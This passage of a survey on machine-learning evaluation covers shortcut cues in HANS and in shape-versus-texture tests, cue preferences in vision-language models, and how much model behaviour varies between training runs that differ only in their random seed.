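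McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in order, and SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence. BERT, then the state of the art, had been pretrained on a large body of text.

| Model | Ordinary test (MNLI) | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong: word overlap | HANS, shortcut wrong: run of words | HANS, shortcut wrong: whole phrase |
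|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Because HANS has two labels, a model that guessed would score about 50% in every column. We would expect a model that uses the shortcut to score near 100% where the shortcut works and near zero where it fails. BERT's accuracy varied more than its averages suggest. It never got a plain swap of subject and object right, but about half the time it correctly judged that "Unless the senators ran, …" does not imply that the senators ran.

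To check whether the sentences were too hard, McCoy and colleagues gave a sample to 95 online participants, who got 76% right, and to three linguists, who got 97%. The online participants did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes did not come from the shortcut. The test sentences were also plausible, and every verb had appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the constructions the test required.

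A harder problem is that a model may fail because it lacks an ability, not because it learned a different rule from the one its developers wanted. DA cannot distinguish two sentences with the same words in a different order, so no training would help it with a swapped subject and object. But other researchers had shown that BERT could make verbs agree with their subjects, which requires identifying the subject. McCoy and colleagues also retrained all four models with 30,000 HANS-like examples added to MNLI. BERT then scored 100% in every category of HANS, and its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. DA still got only 26% of the word-overlap exceptions right.

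Retraining shows that BERT could learn the distinction, but not that it had learned the intended rule even then. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added examples, BERT scored 100% on the missing subject–object swaps but 0% on missing passives. On another group's sentences about comparisons, the extra training raised its accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. (HANS scores can also vary a good deal between training runs that differ only in their seed.)

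### Cats with elephant skin

Each example in HANS has a correct answer. In a cue-conflict test, researchers instead record which cue the model follows when each cue points to a different answer. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used this method in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to test whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape or by surface texture.

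Geirhos and colleagues first removed the texture by testing networks on black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but networks do badly on many unfamiliar kinds of picture, so this did not settle whether they relied on texture. The researchers then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, bottle and elephant. One combination was a cat with elephant skin. They used only source pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly, to make sure that networks could recognise the originals.

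They made 1,280 combined pictures, of which 80 had a shape and a texture from the same category and so did not count. The score uses only answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Even people told to ignore shape and name the texture had a shape bias of about 70%, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024).

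Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%, which shows that the networks' preference for texture was not built into their architecture. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% of the time on the repainted version. Local detail was evidently enough for ordinary ImageNet, and networks trained on it had learned to rely on that detail.

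Other researchers later proposed training methods meant to reduce texture bias. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) trained models repeatedly with such methods and tested them after every pass through the data. Accuracy on texture-altered pictures varied widely between runs, and even between stages of one run with similar validation scores, so anyone who picked the best stage after seeing the test results could mistake luck for progress. When they ranked the methods on each dataset and tested whether the differences exceeded chance, none significantly outperformed plain training. A rank test on a handful of datasets can miss a modest improvement, so the methods may still help, but the earlier evidence for them was weak.

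### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The score is still in use. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports it as a median over categories. But since 2025, several groups have argued that it does not measure what its name suggests.

The formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested many ImageNet-trained CNNs on the original pictures. With the full list of labels available, the top answer matched the shape in an average of 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. The formula gives a texture preference of 84% for these averages, although it leaves out about three quarters of the answers. When Kim and colleagues tested the same networks on the same pictures but allowed only a preselected set of labels, the figures became 20% and 30%, which would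 give a texture preference of 60%.

The ratio is also the same for a model that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures as for one that recognises 8% and 2%, so the shape score can rise because a model has become worse at textures. Kim and colleagues saw something like this when they stored networks' weights at lower and lower precision. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell, but shape bias on the original test rose.

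Many of the pictures are hard to read, as Geirhos and colleagues had pointed out. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. The texture also fills the background as well as the object, so there is often more texture than shape to see. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture in the test pictures raised ordinary networks' shape scores as much as training on repainted pictures did.

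Kim and colleagues propose a replacement with 6,000 new pictures, half of them showing shape alone and half showing texture alone. Instead of counting correct answers, they note the rank $r_i$ of the right label in the model's full list and average its reciprocal:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A correct label ranked second scores 1/2, and one ranked hundredth scores 1/100. Each sensitivity measures how well the model uses one cue. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures.

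This method avoids discarding answers and shows when a model cannot use a cue, but it no longer tests cues that conflict. A model that can use either cue alone may still follow texture when the two disagree. The 0.49 therefore does not refute the claim that ResNet-50 prefers texture, but it shows that the old figure of nearly 80% depends heavily on how the researchers made and scored the pictures.

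### Taking a cue away

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoid cue conflicts in a different way, by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy remains. They reason that a model may follow the more conspicuous cue in a conflict without depending on it in normal pictures. They also suspected that the silhouette icons in the original experiment had nudged people towards shape, so they used written category names instead.

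Cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted the shapes of parts. A filter smoothed away fine texture while keeping most edges, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table gives accuracy as a share of each observer's accuracy on the original photographs.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
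|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Comparisons across columns are weak evidence for this because the treatments were not equally strong. In their own measurements, made with almost the same settings, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A filter that removed texture as thoroughly as the shuffle removed shape might have hurt ResNet-50 more. Comparisons down a column are safer because the people and models were all tested on the same images. They show that local shuffling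 hurt the older ResNet-50 far more than it hurt people or CLIP.

Part of the dispute is over how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, and allow that it may contain small shapes, such as the bottles in a crowd of bottles. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of parts as shape. A network that detects small characteristic pieces could therefore be described as using either texture or shape, and both sets of results are compatible with such a network. The evidence no longer supports the simple claim that image networks rely more on texture than on shape, but older CNNs do seem to depend on local detail in a way that people do not.

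Newer models behave more like people in these tests. Kim and colleagues found that versions of OpenCLIP (an open counterpart of CLIP) and DINOv2, a large vision model, all relied more on shape than on texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders still relied mostly on texture on a small cue-conflict dataset, while versions trained with guidance from language relied more on shape.

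### Models that answer questions about pictures

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. Its user can therefore tell it which cue to use, and a seemingly fixed preference may depend on the wording. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested this with seven cue conflicts, none of which sets shape against texture. These included placing two objects side by side, writing the name of one object across a picture of another, and merging the coarse outlines of one picture (its low spatial frequencies) with the fine detail of another. Every category appeared equally often in every role, so that a preference for the answer "cat" could not be mistaken for a preference for the left side.

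When the question was neutral, the models showed no common pattern of cue preferences. The table shows how often people and four of the models chose the named cue over the competing one.

| Observer | Left over right | Top over bottom | Foreground over background | Coarse outline over fine detail | Pictured object over written word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 51% | 60% | 80% | 68% |
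| Gemma-4-E4B | 62% | 49% | 55% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 72% | 69% | 52% | 44% | 93% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 47% | 35% | 54% | 60% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53% | 62% | 53% | 56% | 88% |

Even within the Qwen3.5 family, the preference for the object over the word ranged from 29% to 97% depending on the model's size. A preference near 50% is ambiguous, because a model could give the two cues similar probabilities on every picture, or strongly favor the object on half the pictures and the word on the other half. Gavrikov and colleagues therefore also examined the models' answer probabilities, and found that they did not show uncertainty between the cues.

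Instructions changed some of these preferences almost completely. Qwen3.5-9B chose the written word 12% of the time after a neutral question and 98.5% of the time when told to go by the text. Telling it to use the fine detail raised its choice of that detail only from 44% to 58%. Examples in the prompt hardly ever helped. For several of the cues where instructions had little effect, simple classifiers performed poorly at identifying the cue from the model's internal representation of the picture. This suggests that the language part of the model received too little information to follow the instruction. Adding trained inputs to the vision part raised the use of coarse or fine detail, and of foreground or background, to between 87% and 99%.

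Few answers had to be discarded in this study, since the models typically named one of the objects shown in well over 90% of cases. But a model that could detect only one of the two cues would also pass this check. VLind-Bench, a benchmark described in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), has a stricter control. It checks that a model has the relevant common knowledge and can perceive what the picture shows, and only then scores whether the model ignores the picture and answers from language alone.

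### Strong evidence or a strong bias

A model may follow a cue because it gives that cue extra weight, or because the cue happened to be clearer in the test. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) separates these two explanations in cases where text and images conflict. In one example, a passage describes a grey sky, the picture shows a blue one, and the question is what colour the sky is.

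They measure a model's preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by the probability of the image's answer. A positive value favours the text. The question alone gives a starting preference $\pi_0$. Adding only the passage changes the log-odds by $e_T$, and adding only the picture changes them by $e_V$. The prediction for passage and picture together is

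$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V.$$

A model with both weights equal to 1 combines the two sources as Bayes' rule prescribes for independent evidence. The ratio $\beta_T/\beta_V$ measures a model's bias towards text. Suppose the passage contributes 4 and the picture −2 before weighting, and the starting preference is zero. If the model gives text a weight of 0.6 and the picture a weight of 1, the total is 0.6 × 4 − 2 = 0.4, and the model chooses the text's answer with a probability of about 60%. An ordinary conflict test would therefore show a lean towards text, even though the model's bias favours images.

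Barua and colleagues tested four open models on 2,765 such conflicts. They blurred the pictures and replaced words in the passages to varying degrees. They fitted the two weights on cases with at most one source damaged, then used them to predict new cases with both damaged. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variance for three models and 69% for Gemma3. A rule that followed the more confident source did much worse. The weights fitted with blur and replaced words also worked almost as well as freshly fitted ones when the researchers instead blacked out parts of the picture and made the passages less relevant.

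On undamaged inputs, the text provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, as expected when the passage states its answer and the picture needs interpreting. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave text only about 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight they gave images, yet Qwen3.5 still favoured the text on one of the three datasets. Earlier reports that such models have "blind faith in text" may therefore mostly reflect text that was clearer than the images.

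The weights can vary with the type of input even within one model. For Qwen2.5-VL, the ratio was 1.06 on documents and 1.45 on photographs. The measurements also cover only the probabilities of two given answers, although these largely agreed with what the models chose after reasoning. Applying the same approach to shape and texture would mean measuring how strongly each cue supports its category on its own, and varying that strength, before attributing the outcome of a conflict to a bias.

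### Strange inputs and unsuspected cues

No photograph shows a cat with elephant skin, so a model's answer to such a picture may be weak evidence of how it handles real cats. Testing people on the same inputs helps to show whether the cues are still there, but not whether the alteration itself causes the model's errors. A better control is to apply the alteration without a conflict, which could be done with the 80 pictures whose shape and texture both come from, for example, a cat. If a network fails on those too, style transfer has damaged the picture, and the network's answers to the conflicting pictures are poor evidence of a preference for either cue. Shuffled pictures have a similar weakness, because the cuts add edges that were not in the photograph.

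Cues that researchers don't suspect are harder to control for. McCoy and colleagues tested word overlap because they had thought of it and could count how often it gave the right answer in the training data. A test of shape against texture will not reveal that a model relies on colour. When Burgert and colleagues included colour in their tests, removing it substantially reduced accuracy on most of their medical image datasets, although it had hardly mattered for everyday photographs. Testing more cues, as Gavrikov and colleagues did, reduces the chance of missing one.

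A shifted test on newly collected data can expose a weakness without researchers having to name a suspected cue in advance. Beery and colleagues found one this way when they tried their animal classifier at new camera locations. But such a result does not identify the cue.

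## Repeated training runs that differ only in the random seed

The BERT model in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* never handled a plain swap of subject and object correctly. That result describes one trained model, and another BERT trained on the same sentences with the same code might have got some of the swaps right. To find out whether a bias comes from the training procedure or is particular to one model, researchers have to repeat the training and test the resulting models.

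The seed is the natural thing to change between runs because it controls the random choices in training and developers usually pick it arbitrarily. If a new seed changes how a model treats subjects and objects, the data and the developer's deliberate choices did not fully determine that behavior.

### The protocol

D'Amour and colleagues used repeated training to find out whether pipelines of the kind people actually use are underspecified. They proceeded roughly as follows:

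1. Take an existing pipeline and pick a detail that should make no practical difference, usually the seed.
2. Train many models that differ only in this detail.
3. Confirm that their held-out scores are nearly equal. If they are not, a developer can already choose between the models by ordinary validation.
4. Run the same stress tests on every model.
5. Check how large the variation on the stress tests is, whether the held-out score predicts it, and whether it is systematic.

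The spread of scores on a robustness test can be compared with the spread of the held-out scores to judge its size. To measure how well the held-out scores predict robustness, D'Amour and colleagues often used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both tests and 0 if the orders are unrelated. If the correlation is high, a developer could pick the model with the best held-out score and get the most robust one as well.

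Variation is systematic if the models really behave differently, and are not just lucky on different test inputs. A little arithmetic helps here. Suppose that the seed has no lasting effect, and that a run gets input $j$ right with probability $p_j$, independently of the other inputs. Over many runs, the variance of the score on $n$ inputs is then

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j(1-p_j) \le \frac{1}{4n}.$$

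Luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points on 100 inputs, 1.6 points on 1,000 and 0.22 points on 50,000. If the scores vary much more than that, some of the models are better than others.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) estimates how much of the variation in test scores between runs reflects real differences and how much is luck. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's test error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of the true error rates was only 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Choosing among the smaller model's runs by validation score therefore barely helped, and the top 15% did only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Validation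 scores were a better guide to test performance for the larger model.

*Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) reports an extreme case of real differences in a system that learns grammar from unlabelled sentences. Across four pools of 24 models that differed only in their seeds, the held-out score for valid parses ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. That pipeline is unreliable, but it fails the third step of the protocol because a developer can use the held-out score to identify the failed runs and discard them.

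### Photographs, eyes and skin

In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On pixelated versions of the test pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. With 50,000 pictures in the validation set, chance could account for at most about a tenth of those 2.4 points. They write that performance on some of the corrupted pictures varied by "orders of magnitude" more than on the standard ones. For pixelation, this is true of the variance, but the standard deviation is only about twenty times as large. They also show that a model's result on one corruption can be a poor guide to its results on others, so the runs can't simply be divided into robust and fragile ones.

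Pretraining on far more data did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues took BiT, a larger image network pretrained on 300 million pictures, and repeated only the fine-tuning, 30 times. Accuracy again varied more on corrupted pictures than on ordinary ones. But accuracy on ObjectNet, a separately collected set of photographs, had a correlation of 0.47 with accuracy on ImageNet, so a developer who picked the run with the best ImageNet score would have had a fair chance of getting a better-than-average run on ObjectNet. A pipeline can therefore leave some properties almost entirely to chance while partly determining others.

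D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models, differing only in the random seed, to detect diabetic eye disease in images of the retina. They then tested the models on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC varied more between seeds on the new camera type than on those in the training data. A clinic with the new camera could therefore get a better or worse model depending on the seed, and the validation results would not have revealed this.

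The evidence from skin pictures is weaker. Models for recognising common skin conditions had stable accuracy overall, while their accuracy for particular skin types varied from seed to seed. But each skin type has fewer pictures than the whole test set, so its accuracy varies more by chance. D'Amour and colleagues checked this with permutation tests, which measure how often a random regrouping of the data would give as large an effect. Most of the variation by skin type was compatible with sampling noise. D'Amour and Heller's summary presents the camera and skin results side by side as if they were equally strong, though it does caution that laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated the skin types from photographs and may have mislabelled some.

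### Kidneys and genes

In another medical experiment, D'Amour and colleagues varied the type of network cell as well as the seed. They trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent cell. The records contain physiological signals, such as the level of a substance in the blood, and operational ones, such as the time at which staff took the sample. Both can help to predict an injury. The models had similar ordinary test scores but differed in how much they relied on the operational signals, so a change in a hospital's routine would affect some of them more than others. Some of this difference may come from the type of cell, which developers choose deliberately.

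The genetic experiment varied the choice of genetic variants instead of the random seed. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many variants. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so researchers can pick one to represent its neighbours, and the choice hardly matters in the population that supplied the training data. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 scores that differed in these choices. Variants are inherited together in different patterns in another population, so a representative that worked well in the first may work poorly in the second. The rank correlation between the scores' performance in the two populations was 0.135, so choosing the best score in the first population would have been little better than choosing at random for the second.

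### Proofs of robustness

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, applied the same idea to a property that a computer can prove. A classifier $f$ is certifiably robust at a picture $x$ if a verification program proves that no small change to the pixels alters the answer:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

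The left side says that no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

Le and Cao trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and ran the verifier on 100 test digits. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the verifier certified 54.3% of the digits on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, nearly six times what would be expected from chance with 100 inputs. When the researchers split the digits into two halves, networks with more certified digits in one half also had more in the other, with correlations of at least 0.966, so the differences between networks were systematic.

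The evidence is much weaker for detecting frost in pictures of the Martian surface. The standard deviation of 11.8 points that Le and Cao emphasise, compared with 0.198 for accuracy, is the largest of six values, one for each $\varepsilon$ they tried. The other five are between 4.9 and 6.3, and chance alone could produce a value of about 5. The correlation between the two halves fell as low as 0.311, as one would expect if much of the spread was noise.

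Even the result for digits has two caveats. Le and Cao stopped each run when its test accuracy reached a threshold, so the accuracies were bound to be close. The share of certified digits is also very sensitive to $\varepsilon$, falling from 81.6% to 22.3% as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.006 to 0.008. In that range, a slight difference in how much change a network tolerates greatly changes the number of proofs. The networks may therefore have been more alike than the 28.9-point gap suggests, though the gap would still matter to a buyer who requires robustness at 0.007.

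Le and Cao also looked at 11 earlier papers that reported improvements in certified robustness. None gave a confidence interval, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points, well below the spread between seeds for the digit networks. Some of those improvements could be due to lucky seeds. However, Le and Cao trained their networks with an ordinary classification loss, and networks trained specifically for robustness may vary less.

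### A hundred copies of BERT

The clearest example of seeds producing different rules comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, the collection of premises and hypotheses. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

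On ordinary MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tended to make the same mistakes. Two models that are each wrong on 16% of examples could disagree on as many as 32%, but the average pair disagreed on only 6.9%. All 100 models were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on the same 526.

McCoy and colleagues then ran the models on HANS, the test on which matching words gives the wrong answer half the time. The models differed most on pairs of sentences that share all their words but don't mean the same thing, where accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

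| Shared words, but the hypothesis does not follow | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase with a preposition | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The BERT in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* scored 16% on such sentences, which is well inside the range. It did fail on swaps, but the same pipeline with a different seed could have produced a model that got 66% of them right. That is still only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, so none of the 100 models had fully learned the difference between a subject and an object for this task.

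HANS builds its sentences from templates, so a model that mishandles one sentence will probably mishandle hundreds like it. The bound on luck therefore doesn't strictly apply, because it treats inputs as independent. But consistent behaviour on a whole template is what we would expect if the models had learned different rules, and there is separate evidence that they had. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes an analysis by Juneja and colleagues of the 100 models. They found that the models that did relatively well on these sentences and those that matched words lay in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of possible weights within which one can move from one good model to another without passing through much worse ones. We wouldn't expect this separation between runs that had learned the same rule and were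 just lucky on different sentences.

McCoy and colleagues think that the training loss has many low points that the learner is equally likely to reach, so the starting weights and the order of examples determine where it ends up. To reduce the variation between runs, they suggest stronger inductive biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. They expected even more variation if someone repeated the pretraining too.

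D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned the results to get 100 models. These scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07, so a model's rank on MNLI was almost no help in predicting its rank on HANS. However, a low correlation is more likely when scores fall in such a narrow range.

They also measured how much the models relied on gender. With models that rate how similar two sentences are, they checked whether a sentence about a nurse, for example, was rated closer to one about a woman or to one about a man. They then compared this lean with the actual proportion of women in each of many occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others. All the models had learned the association between gender and occupation, but the seed affected how closely their ratings followed it.

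### Language models trained from scratch

Most of these experiments repeated only the fine-tuning of BERT, which is now an old model. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the whole pretraining of small autoregressive language models. They assembled ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). The seed changed both the starting weights and how the training documents were grouped into batches.

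Average performance was stable. On the tasks where every size did better than guessing, only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and in both of them the training loss had suddenly spiked. Individual answers were less stable. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}.$$

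Agreement between models trained with different seeds, corrected for chance, was about 0.5 at the end of training. If two models would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, they give the same answer to 62.5% of them. Small models often cannot tell which answer is right, though, so different answers do not necessarily mean that the models have learned different rules.

Gender bias scores also varied between these runs, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute the variation to unreliable benchmarks, which have too few items or badly written ones, rather than to real differences between the models. The same doubt applies to any stress test. Before concluding that a seed changed a model's bias, researchers need to know that the test gives consistent results for a single model.

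Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' predictions directly instead of using benchmarks with right and wrong answers. They took five of the ten runs at each size, computed the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of each pair of runs, and averaged it over all pairs and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text.

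For about the first 16 of 143,000 training steps, all models give every token nearly the same probability, so they agree without having learned anything. Until about step 256, they learn how common each token is and become more alike. They then begin to use context, and their predictions diverge sharply until about step 2,000. After that they slowly converge again, the larger ones faster. The smallest models end up about as far apart as they began.

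The loss falls throughout, even while the models are moving apart. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that the runs can all get closer to the true distribution of text in different ways. The runs agreed best on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, they were further apart at the end of training than at the start. This is a milder version of the freedom that the mathematics allows for rare beginnings. The differences appeared on text from the same source as the training data, so strange prompts were not needed to find them.

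Larger models seem to converge faster, so very large ones might end up nearly identical. But this trend was measured only up to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and only on ordinary text. The hundred BERTs also agreed well on ordinary examples, so agreement there may not extend to unusual inputs.

Models' grammatical preferences can be stable across seeds. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) built 96 artificial languages that differed in features such as word order and case marking, and trained three small GPT-2 models from scratch on each. For 34 grammatical phenomena, they tested whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a version with one error. The grammatical sentence received the higher probability 88.4% of the time on average. The median disagreement between seeds was only 0.020, but the mean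 was 0.061 and a tenth of the cases were above 0.160, so instability was concentrated in a minority of cases.

Differences in the training data may explain why this result differs from the BERT results. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld generated each training corpus from the same grammar that they later tested. A model that assigns high probability to the wrong case ending will predict millions of training sentences badly, so the loss pushes every run towards the same rule. MNLI, by contrast, contains hardly any examples where word matching gives the wrong label. Both studies fit what one would expect, which is for runs to learn the same rule when the training data determine it and to differ, at least sometimes, when the data leave it open.

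*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies language models trained first on an artificial language of interleaved brackets and then on ordinary text. With three seeds, the bracket training raised the average score on a range of tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but its effect on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. A researcher who used only one seed could have reported either that bracket training helps with grammar or that it hurts.

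### When every run fails alike

Repeated training can also help separate two causes of failure. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it, and a network trained on such pictures can learn to associate the ink with cancer. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler and colleagues, 2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe and found that ink raised its melanoma scores and made it flag more harmless moles as cancer.

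D'Amour and colleagues treat ink as an example of a structural mismatch between training and use. Like the background behind the blurred cows, ink improves the held-out score if it is also correlated with cancer in the held-out pictures. All runs should therefore learn to use it and fail in the same way. If a pipeline is only underspecified, some runs may have the fault and others may not.

The two cases need different remedies. If the runs differ, a developer can train several models and keep the one that does best on a stress test. If relying on the ink lowers the test error, there may be no good run to keep, and the developer has to change the data, for example by removing the marked pictures or cropping out the ink. The argument implies that other runs would have failed too, which is plausible, but Winkler and colleagues tested only one network.

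Runs with different seeds can all behave the same way even when the held-out test does not reward that behaviour. All 100 BERTs failed on passives, scoring 4% at most. Yet training on HANS-like sentences had fixed this failure without lowering BERT's MNLI score, so a model that handled passives correctly could have scored just as well on the held-out test. The runs failed alike because they shared an inductive bias that changing the seed does not remove. It came from the pretrained weights, the optimiser or the training examples' lack of guidance on passives.

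Such a shared bias produces no variation for the protocol to measure. Suppose 50 classifiers all identify cows by the grass around them. They agree on every picture, including every picture of a cow on a beach, so the spread between seeds is zero. A developer who looked only at the spread would conclude that the pipeline is well specified. Testing on pictures of cows on beaches would reveal the failure, but somebody would have to think of building that test, and one model would be enough to run it on.

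A few runs can miss a behaviour that other seeds would produce. If a behaviour appears in none of $k$ runs, the 95% upper limit on its probability is $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$, which is 3% for 100 runs, 26% for ten and 63% for three. In a study cited by McCoy and colleagues, Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks to combine lookup tables. Most failed to generalise to new combinations, but a small number did well. With three or ten seeds, the researchers would probably have concluded that such networks can't generalise to new combinations.

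Repeated runs are hardest with large language models because training them takes so much compute. The main experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale* used one run per setting, since those with 3-billion-parameter models alone took about 1.07 trillion tokens of training. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by another group, but that group has not released the intermediate models. Repeating fine-tuning takes less compute, but every copy starts from the same pretrained weights and inherits whatever bias they contain.

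## Surveys of many models: when the held-out score predicts the rest

Studies of repeated runs compare models whose held-out scores are almost equal. Developers more often choose between models that differ substantially, such as a small network and a large one. In those cases, the held-out score can predict very well how a model will do on other data.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, provide the strongest evidence that a held-out score can predict accuracy on other data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern convolutional networks, and varied the architecture, optimiser, seed and amount of training data. They plotted each model's accuracy on a test set drawn differently from the training data against its accuracy on a held-out set drawn the same way. In most of the comparisons, the points fell close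 to a line, so models with equal held-out scores usually had similar accuracy on the other test set.

The table shows some of these comparisons. R² is the share of the variation in the second accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. Miller and colleagues fitted the lines after applying the probit transform to both accuracies. The probit transform is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, and it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

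| Training data | What differs in the second test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New pictures, collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New pictures, collected in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same categories, pictures from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
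| Computer-rendered objects | Different lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually lose accuracy on the second test set, so the lines do not follow the diagonal, but the size of the drop is predictable. Models trained on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 were less accurate on both test sets but stayed on the same line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for several of these pairs, any model trained in the ordinary way lands within one percentage point of the accuracy the line predicts. If they are right, a developer who expects that kind of change can pick the model with the best held-out score.

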